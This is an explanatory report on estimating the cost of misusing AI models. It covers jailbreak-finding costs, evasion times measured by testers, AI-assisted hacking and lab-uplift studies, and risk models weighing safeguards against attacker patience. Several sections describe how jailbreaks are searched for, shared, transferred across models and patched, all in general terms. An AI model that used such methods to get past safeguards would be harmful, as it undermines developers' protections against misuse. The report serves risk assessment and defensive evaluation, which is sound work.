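FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in November its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, still gave only the July results. The figures for newer models are success rates rather than prices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on a chemical weapons request at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average for Gemini and 71 for GPT. But these rates are for individual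 requests, and a universal jailbreak would be harder to find.

### Expert hours

AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its best-known comparison, it tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second over seven hours, about 40 times as long. At $100 an hour, the cost of the specialists' time rose from $17 to more than $700.

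The factor of 40 compares two different tasks. The testers used a public jailbreak on the first system, and the ten minutes exclude the work of inventing it. For the second system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. The comparison shows that the public jailbreaks they knew were no longer enough, but not that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times harder.

Davies, who leads the testing team, reported that getting past a single model's safeguards took five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for others, a factor of 30. The team also found a tenfold difference between developers, with the latest models taking from 30 minutes to five hours. AISI attributes such gaps mostly to how much each company invests. Some safeguards, such as a separate model that monitors conversations, may cover only one kind of misuse. Biological misuse may also be easier to block without hindering legitimate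 users, because some of the dangerous requests have few harmless purposes.

FAR.AI's data are consistent with this. When it sent requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before the model began to answer, but none of the cyber requests. Claude Fable 5 blocked every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol let nearly all the chemical requests through to the model, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there either, so early blocking isn't the only effective defence.

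In 2025, Davies's figure for getting past one model's safeguards was ten minutes for everything outside biology. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards was six hours, which suggests that cyber safeguards have since improved at some companies. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the 2025 category was much broader.

Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". The testers keep improving their methods, so if getting past the safeguards still took seven hours after two years, the safeguards would have improved too. Hours also don't measure the computation used. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff using their own software to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions. Such software reduces the hours an expert needs but increases the bill for the model's answers.

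### Bans and identity checks

Neither the dollar prices nor the expert hours include the cost of losing accounts. A search for a jailbreak produces many refused requests, which a developer can notice. By FAR.AI's figures, a random search on Grok takes about 640 requests, because it tries about 16 combinations on 40 requests each across the five domains. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Grok refuses 600 of those requests, SpaceXAI closes an account after 20 refusals, and a new account costs $10. The attacker would then need about 30 accounts, which would raise the average cost from $58 to about $358.

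Identity checks could raise the cost further, because an attacker would have to steal or buy a verified identity and would be easier to trace. Anthropic currently expects Claude Fable 5 to block high-risk hacking tasks even for security professionals, until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. *c*₁ would then include the price of a convincing identity, which a novice might not be able to get at all.

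Some safeguards reduce what a successful attacker gets. When Fable 5's filters detect a hacking request, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a person who thinks they have jailbroken Fable may be reading another model's answer. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said this had happened when a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable's safeguards. The company said the answers that did come from Fable contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but a test that counts any compliant answer as a success would wrongly count both kinds of answer as jailbreaks.

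### Patching and sharing

The prices so far are mostly for finding a jailbreak (*D* in the earlier notation). Each use costs only the price of the requests (*q*), often a few cents each. Patching limits the number of uses that share the cost of the search. If attackers use a jailbreak *f* times a day and the developer blocks it after *T* days, the average cost per use is

*D* / (*fT*) + *q*

Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work to find, costing $700, and people use it ten times a day. Finding it adds $10 to the cost of each use if the developer blocks it after a week, but only $1 if the developer takes ten weeks. A faster patch therefore makes misuse more expensive, even if the next jailbreak is just as easy to find.

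Publishing a jailbreak spares others the cost of searching for one, but it also makes the developer more likely to see and block it. An attacker planning a long project might therefore prefer to keep a jailbreak private and pay the full search cost, *D*, alone.

Developers vary in how quickly they patch jailbreaks. After the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter. According to the security company F5, Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests but also stops some legitimate coding requests. Other reports may lead to no action. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers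 a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Before publishing its July report, FAR.AI sent an unredacted copy to all the companies it tested, so some of the jailbreaks behind its prices may no longer work.

Developers have begun to treat the effort needed to reuse a jailbreak as a separate measure. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak partly by how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

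A shared jailbreak may also work on models it wasn't made for. One that got ChatGPT to produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The testers also spent about 45 minutes developing their own attack, which would cost $75 at $100 an hour. An attacker who copied the public jailbreak could have saved that time.

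## What does the harmful task itself cost once the model helps?

An attacker with a capable, cooperative model still has to pay to carry out the harmful task (*c*₃ in the definition of misuse cost). In hacking, the model can do much of the work, so testers can measure a large part of this cost from the bill for running the model. In biology, laboratory skill, materials and time make up most of the cost.

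### Expected cost per success

Models often fail at hard tasks, so an attacker has to budget for failures as well as for the attempt that works. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests models' hacking abilities, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If attempts are alike, this equals

expected cost per success = cost of an attempt / chance that it succeeds

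An attempt that costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time costs an average of $200 per success, because an attacker needs about 100 attempts. Many criminals can afford that, so a model with a 1% success rate can still be useful to them.

| Task | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| Irregular's cryptography challenge | $3.81 | 1.7% | $224 |
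| Irregular's network challenge | $40.18 | 4.16% | $965 |
| Search for flaws in smart contracts | $1.22 | 0.07% | $1,738 |

The last row comes from an experiment by Xiao, Killian and colleagues. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In October 2025, the team ran a GPT-5 agent once on simulated copies of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. The agent found two flaws at a total cost of $3,476. Each flaw let it take $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109 per flaw. The attack was profitable even though its success rate was about a sixtieth of the rate in Irregular's network challenge.

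The expected cost can understate what an attacker must budget to be fairly sure of succeeding. If each attempt costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of one success is $200. A 50% chance of at least one success costs $138, but a 95% chance costs $598, about three times the expected cost.

The cost per success also depends on how long the tester lets each attempt run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a $1 attempt succeeds 1% of the time and each doubling of the budget adds three points. The cost per success is then $100 with a budget of $1, $50 with $2, $57 with $4 and $80 with $8. It falls and then rises because very short attempts rarely succeed and very long ones waste money on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI found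 the same pattern in its own data and in Irregular's.

Many tests stop too early to find the lowest point. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and even then an average run cost only about $10. If a model never succeeds, Irregular asks testers to report what they spent, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

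### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a failure costs the attacker only the price of the attempt. But a failed attack can alert the target. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *g* the chance that a failed attempt leads the target to shut the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*]

If *s* is 1% and *g* is 10%, this is about 9%, and spending more money cannot raise it. An attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another and still pays an average of $200 per success, after trying about 11 targets, but one who wants a particular target will probably fail. Irregular therefore recommends its measure for assessing criminals who attack many systems, not a state going after a specific one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that an attacker may get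 only one chance to use an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Reliability can then matter more than average cost.

Attempts may also not be independent. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 50 tries at triggering each of 18 known flaws in the Firefox browser. It triggered seven of them every time, so luck played little part there. In the extreme case, a model would always succeed on one target in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average success rate would be 1%, but retrying the same target would never change the result.

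The third problem is telling a success from a failure. Software can confirm some kinds of flaw automatically. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), all 112 flaws of this kind that an earlier Claude model reported in Firefox were real. A person has to check other findings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. If an expert paid $100 an hour took two hours to check each of these five reports, checking would add $1,000 to the cost of finding the one real flaw.

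### What AI hacking costs

Finding unknown software flaws is now fairly cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, and the most serious flaw had been in the code for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker who needed a flaw that serious would therefore need to budget closer to $20,000 than $50. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

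A jump in the number of flaws found doesn't prove that each one became cheaper to find. In May 2026, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported was 262% above their 2025 average. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. One participant, Palo Alto Networks, said that the latest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but didn't say what that cost.

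The costs are clearer for flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. Attackers can still exploit these flaws because many users install fixes late. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 21 recently fixed flaws in Windows. It triggered 18 for about $2,200, or $120 each. It then produced eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. This kind of work used to take an expert weeks, and two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, four times as much. The $2,000 doesn't cover finding victims, delivering the exploit, avoiding detection or getting access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted.

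AISI measures longer attacks on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

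AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on this network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of the three completed the attack. If a run of the later Mythos Preview cost five times as much as one of Opus 4.6, a successful takeover would cost about $710 at a 60% success rate (5 × $85 / 0.6). Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

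A cheap model is the better choice for any task it can do reliably. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker therefore needs to pay for the strongest model only on the hardest steps.

All these costs would probably be higher against a well-defended company. In AISI's simulation, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody fights back, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. With real alarms, a failed attempt could alert the target.

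### Replacing the attacker's skill

Two studies by the research organisation RAND show how much the cost depends on whether a person or the model does the work. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom could use leading chatbots from 2025. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

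The chatbots' safeguards account for some of this. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. But the participants' lack of skill was probably a greater obstacle. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using two Claude models and simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

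The models themselves had improved between the two studies, so the change from chatbot to agent doesn't explain all of the gain. The $20 may also be slightly too low, because one model built on progress another had left on the target system. But participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, and even at $20 an hour, that time would have cost $160 per person, usually for no result on the harder ones. A trial that only measures how much a chatbot helps a person can badly overstate the cost of misuse if an agent could do the task alone.

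### Why biology is different

Agents can't yet replace people in most laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work on a computer, while people still do the physical work. If design accounts for a fifth of a project's cost, a model that helps only with design saves at most 20%, even if it does all of that work for free. Automated laboratories could increase the savings by taking over some of the physical work.

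*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that practical skill matters especially in biology because the starting materials occur in nature. Governments can make nuclear weapons harder to build by controlling uranium and plutonium, but they can't control biological materials in the same way. Novices' lack of skill in complex procedures is therefore one of the main barriers to misuse.

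The largest public trial of AI's effect on that barrier ran for eight weeks in mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models that had no filters for dangerous requests. Participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

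Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was 17 percentage points and statistically significant. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

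Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If an attempt costs the same with or without AI, a factor of 1.4 cuts the expected cost per success by about 30%, and a factor of 2.62 by about 60%. At the low end of the range, AI would raise the expected cost per success.

The trial also shows that the computing bill is small. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $35 at an assumed $25 per million. Attending all 39 four-hour sessions took 156 hours, worth $3,120 at $20 an hour. With a success rate of about 5%, that comes to roughly $60,000 of labour for each person who completed the core tasks. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to buy or get access to. A failed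 attempt also takes a novice two months, whereas a hacker can retry a $2 attempt within minutes.

These results surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. But a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

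The trial isn't good evidence that AI gives no help. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models used are now more than a year old, and 40% of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. On the other hand, the participants did the steps as separate exercises, which is easier than running a whole project.

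AISI's findings are more worrying. In one study, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus if they used a leading model, according to CSIS. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", but multiplying the odds by 4.7 increases the likelihood by less than that. If 20% of people succeed without AI, for example, the share rises to 54%, or 2.7 times as many. AISI also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to fix failed experiments, and that laboratory workers could carry out protocols the models had written.

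AISI also reports from internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. This is consistent with the 153-person trial, in which some novices succeeded with AI and some without it. Knowing whether the model lowered the cost requires the success rate of similar people who didn't have it. The study of written plans made that comparison but measured only planning.

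### Which barrier was stopping the attacker?

CSIS calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a believable path to harm. How much a model matters therefore depends on what else the attacker lacks.

Suppose a harmful project requires a sound plan, competent laboratory work and the right materials, and a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 90% but changes nothing else.

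| Attacker | Laboratory work succeeds | Gets materials | Overall chance without the model | Overall chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| Equipped laboratory new to the problem | 90% | 100% | 18% | 81% |

The model multiplies both attackers' chances of success by 4.5. But the novice still almost always fails, while the laboratory goes from probably failing to probably succeeding. If the novice had no way to get the materials, the model would make no difference. A study that reports only a multiple, such as 4.7 times the odds, can't distinguish these cases.

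CSIS gives an example of a model helping people who already had the other resources. In research published in August 2026, scientists used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of about one in 18 is useful to a laboratory that can make and test hundreds of designs, but a novice couldn't test even one. Similarly, AI might help a state develop nuclear weapons if the state already has reactors and engineers.

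Forecasters also expect a model's help in the laboratory to have a limited effect on the overall danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future repeat of the 153-person trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood. This would happen if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the danger and their part grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2).

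In hacking, the scarce resource was often an expert who could turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview did that for about $2,000, which lowered a barrier that had stopped many people. The remaining steps, such as reaching the victim and avoiding detection, now make up a larger share of an attack's cost. Installing fixes sooner helps defenders, because an exploit doesn't work on a system that no longer has the flaw.

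## How does a misuse cost become an estimate of risk?

A low misuse cost leads to harm only if somebody wants to cause the harm and will pay that much. Suppose a model lets an attacker commit either of two crimes for $5,000. If a thousand people a year would pay that to commit the first, and each does $20,000 of damage, the total is $20 million a year. If nobody wants to commit the second, it does no damage. An estimate of risk therefore has to include how many people would attempt the misuse, how much each would spend, and how much damage a success would do.

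Clymer and colleagues combine these in an "uplift model", which estimates the expected harm a hosted AI model adds each year. They wrote it for an imaginary developer and call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it sets out each step from effort to harm.

### From evasion time to expected harm

The calculation covers only novice actors, who have less than $30,000, and only attempts that last more than two weeks. It measures cost in time, so the $30,000 limit determines who counts as a novice but doesn't appear in the formulas.

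The developer first measures how long the safeguards delay people trying to misuse the model. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the harm, and hired testers try to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's safeguard evasion curve plots requests answered against time spent. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds time for each ban a real user would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer then combines the curves into *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

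Experts then estimate two time-cost curves: *P*₀(*t*), a novice's chance of success after time *t* without the AI model, and *P*₁(*t*), the chance with an unguarded version. They also estimate the willingness-to-pay distribution, *f*(*t*), which describes how much time different novices will invest. If novices make *N* attempts a year and each success does *H* of damage, the expected harm is

*R* = *NH* ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

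The integral is the average chance of success over patient and impatient novices. Using *P*₀ gives the risk without the AI model, *R*₀, and using *P*₁ gives the risk before safeguards, *R*₁. (The paper's printed formula for *R*₀ contains *P*₁, evidently a misprint, since its own definitions include a separate curve for that case.)

Safeguards delay the novice's progress. If an unhindered novice sends *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) days longer but give the same chance of success, so the new curve, *P*₂, satisfies

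*P*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *P*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose the novice makes two requests a day and has a 1% chance of success after 60 requests, which take 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice reaches 1% after 60 days. Putting *P*₂ into the first formula gives the risk after safeguards, *R*₂. The harm the guarded model adds is *R*₂ − *R*₀.

### A worked example

In this invented example, novices make 100 attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. Weak safeguards double the time a given amount of work with the model takes, and strong safeguards quadruple it. With the unguarded model, half a month of work gives a 0.2% chance of success and a quarter of a month gives no chance.

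| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance without the model | Unguarded model | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 15% | 0.6% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 8 months | 5% | 1.6% | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| **Average chance** | | 0.20% | 3.60% | 1.25% | 0.36% |
| **Expected harm per year** | | $2.0 million | $36.0 million | $12.5 million | $3.6 million |
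| **Harm the model adds** | | | $34.0 million | $10.5 million | $1.6 million |

For each month of useful work, the novice spends one extra month on evasion if safeguards are weak and three if they are strong. That threefold rise in evasion time cuts the added harm by 85%, from $10.5 million to $1.6 million. The reduction is more than proportional because most novices give up early, while their chance of success is still very low.

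Some of the simplifications make safeguards look better than they are. The calculation assumes that novices send the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards slow them down, but a novice who used the guarded model only for the hardest questions would lose less time. The calculation also holds the number of attempts fixed, although a cheaper crime may attract more people.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues used example figures to simulate a universal jailbreak appearing after release. The added risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because novices still needed time to carry out their attempts. The hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, which would be fast enough in that case but too slow for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

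### How much would attackers spend?

Developers can measure evasion time, but they have to ask experts how long novices would persist. The next table repeats the example, changing only how long novices would persist.

| Novices' patience | Shares who spend 1, 2, 4 and 8 months | Harm added, unguarded | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% | $20.2 million | $5.6 million | $0.6 million |
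| Medium | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | $34.0 million | $10.5 million | $1.6 million |
| High | 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% | $69.7 million | $23.1 million | $4.3 million |

With the same strong safeguards in place, a developer that accepted up to $4 million of added harm a year could release the model if patience is low or medium, but not if patience is high.

The guess about patience also matters more as safeguards improve. Assuming high rather than low patience multiplies the estimated added harm by about 3.5 for the unguarded model, but by about 7 with strong safeguards. Strong safeguards stop the impatient majority, so most of the remaining risk comes from a few very persistent people, whom experts probably know least about.

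Willingness to pay can also guide a developer's spending. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. This keeps novices from getting the cheapest jailbreaks, and the developer learns what to patch.

The misuse cost hardly matters to a wealthy attacker. Safeguards that add $20,000 to the cost of an attack would use up two thirds of the largest budget a novice can have, but only 2% of a $1 million budget. If a model raised a rich group's chance of doing $1 billion of damage by one percentage point, a single attempt a year would add $10 million to the expected annual harm, about as much as all the novices in the example add under weak safeguards. Clymer and colleagues don't calculate this risk in their safety case. They rely on experts' judgment that the AI model adds significant risk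 only by helping novices.

### The cheapest available model

An attacker who can't afford to misuse one model can try another. Timm and colleagues write that people stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around". The relevant cost is therefore that of the attacker's cheapest option, which may be to do without AI. If the cheapest existing option costs *C*₁ and a new model's misuse cost is *C*, releasing the new model saves the attacker *C*₁ − *C*, or nothing if *C* is higher.

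The table follows three releases for one crime, with invented figures.

| Event | New model's misuse cost | Cheapest option afterwards | People who would pay that much | Attackers the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any AI model | | $40,000 | 10 | |
| First release | $5,000 | $5,000 | 200 | 190 |
| Second release | $6,000 | $5,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Third release | $4,500 | $4,500 | 215 | 15 |

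The first model with a low misuse cost adds nearly all the attackers, and the second adds none, although its misuse cost is almost as low and it would have added many had it come first. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, therefore depends on what other developers have already released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts this reasoning for open-weight models that only repeat abilities already cheap elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations don't include the comparison systematically. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss.

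The second release adds no risk only if attackers behave as the table assumes. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions for this. The first two are that attackers know the other model can help them and that they can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider both questionable. An attacker might know only the most famous model, for instance, or lack the hardware to run an open-weight one. The third condition is that using both models together is no better than using one, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. Two models with different strengths may enable an attack that neither could support alone.

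A developer also needs to know how well its competitors' models resist misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that companies often lack this information and have a motive to overrate their own safeguards. Independent tests that apply the same attacks to several models, such as FAR.AI's, would be better evidence than a company's own judgement.

### When each release excuses the next

In the table, withdrawing either of the first two models would change nothing, and withdrawing the third would remove 15 attackers. Each developer could truthfully say that its model makes little difference, yet the three together account for 205 extra attackers. Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal problem, in which a worker becomes ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have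 fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.

Small reductions in cost can also add up. If each of 20 successive releases lowers the cost of a crime by 10%, the cost falls from $40,000 to about $4,900, even though no release looks dramatically different from the one before it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. The twentieth release saves an attacker about $35,100 compared with the first baseline, but only about $540 compared with the second. Developers don't consistently say which baseline they use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise unnoticed as a result.

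The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that judging models by marginal risk lets a developer make each increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total still rises by 10%. A commenter replied with an example about losing control of AI rather than misuse, in which a third reckless developer raises the chance of catastrophe only from 86.4% to 89.3%. The example supports the claim that later entrants add less risk, but a small increase is little comfort when the risk is already so high.

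The argument has affected company policy. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework at that time allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition limits a race to the bottom, but a company could still keep lowering its standards as long as a competitor's fell too and stayed slightly lower.

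### Limits on total risk

A limit on total harm, measured against a world without AI, would not change with each release. Other industries set such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how AI developers and regulators could use similar limits, called risk thresholds.

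A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may become. Koessler and colleagues contrast it with a capability threshold, which limits what a model may be able to do before it needs more protection. People ultimately care about risk, but capability is easier to test. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

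The same approach could produce a target for misuse cost. In the worked example, assuming medium patience, a limit of $4 million of added harm rules out safeguards that only double a novice's time but permits those that quadruple it. The assumptions about attackers would go into setting the target, so testers would only need to measure the time and compare it with the target.

Koessler and colleagues warn against deciding whether to release a model based on a risk estimate alone. Estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Measurement also can't determine how much harm is acceptable in return for a model's benefits. Someone has to decide that, and they consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so.

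### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) later gave more detailed estimates for hacking, covering nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In this model, AI can change all four numbers, whereas Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts and the damage fixed.

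Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated these numbers for ransomware attacks on small businesses. They considered how the numbers would change as AI models solved harder tasks on two hacking tests. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

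A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each number from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible damage that reflects the experts' uncertainty. The average can depend heavily on a few high estimates. If eight experts expect $1 million of damage and one expects $100 million, the average is $12 million, which is far from every expert's estimate. In the ransomware study, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the results.

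Because experts' time is expensive, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different experts and make the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack. For small-business ransomware, where they had both human and AI estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

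With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of the nine kinds of attack. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the AI estimator's ranges were narrower than those in the baseline data. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates are also out of date, since they treat AI solving every task used from the two tests as a future case, and by July 2026 leading models were already solving about 93% of one test.

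In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm to society. They call the figure illustrative, and most of the inputs are their own assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
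| All cybercrime does $100 billion of damage a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| All cybercrime does $1 trillion of damage a year | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' AI prevents half of the added low-skill crime | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' AI prevents all of it | $18.25 billion |

The yearly total in every row is far above $1 billion, the benchmark Anterola and colleagues take from California's SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law applies that figure to a single incident. The conclusion also depends on assumptions that the table doesn't vary, such as how much more often attackers would succeed with the model's help.

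To compare ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted users, and can be higher for open weights. Keeping the result below $1 billion would require a factor of about 1.5%. Nobody has shown that any real safeguards achieve a factor that low, and the factors in the paper are guesses. Measured misuse costs could improve these guesses by showing which attackers could still afford to get past the safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' study, already allows evaluators to use attack tests and uplift studies as evidence alongside test scores.

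### Harms with almost no record

Anterola and colleagues declined to give a comparable figure for biological attacks. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check an estimate against surveys, breach reports and insurance claims. Experts can estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete each stage of a sophisticated biological attack, but such attacks have been so rare that researchers have almost nothing to check those estimates against.

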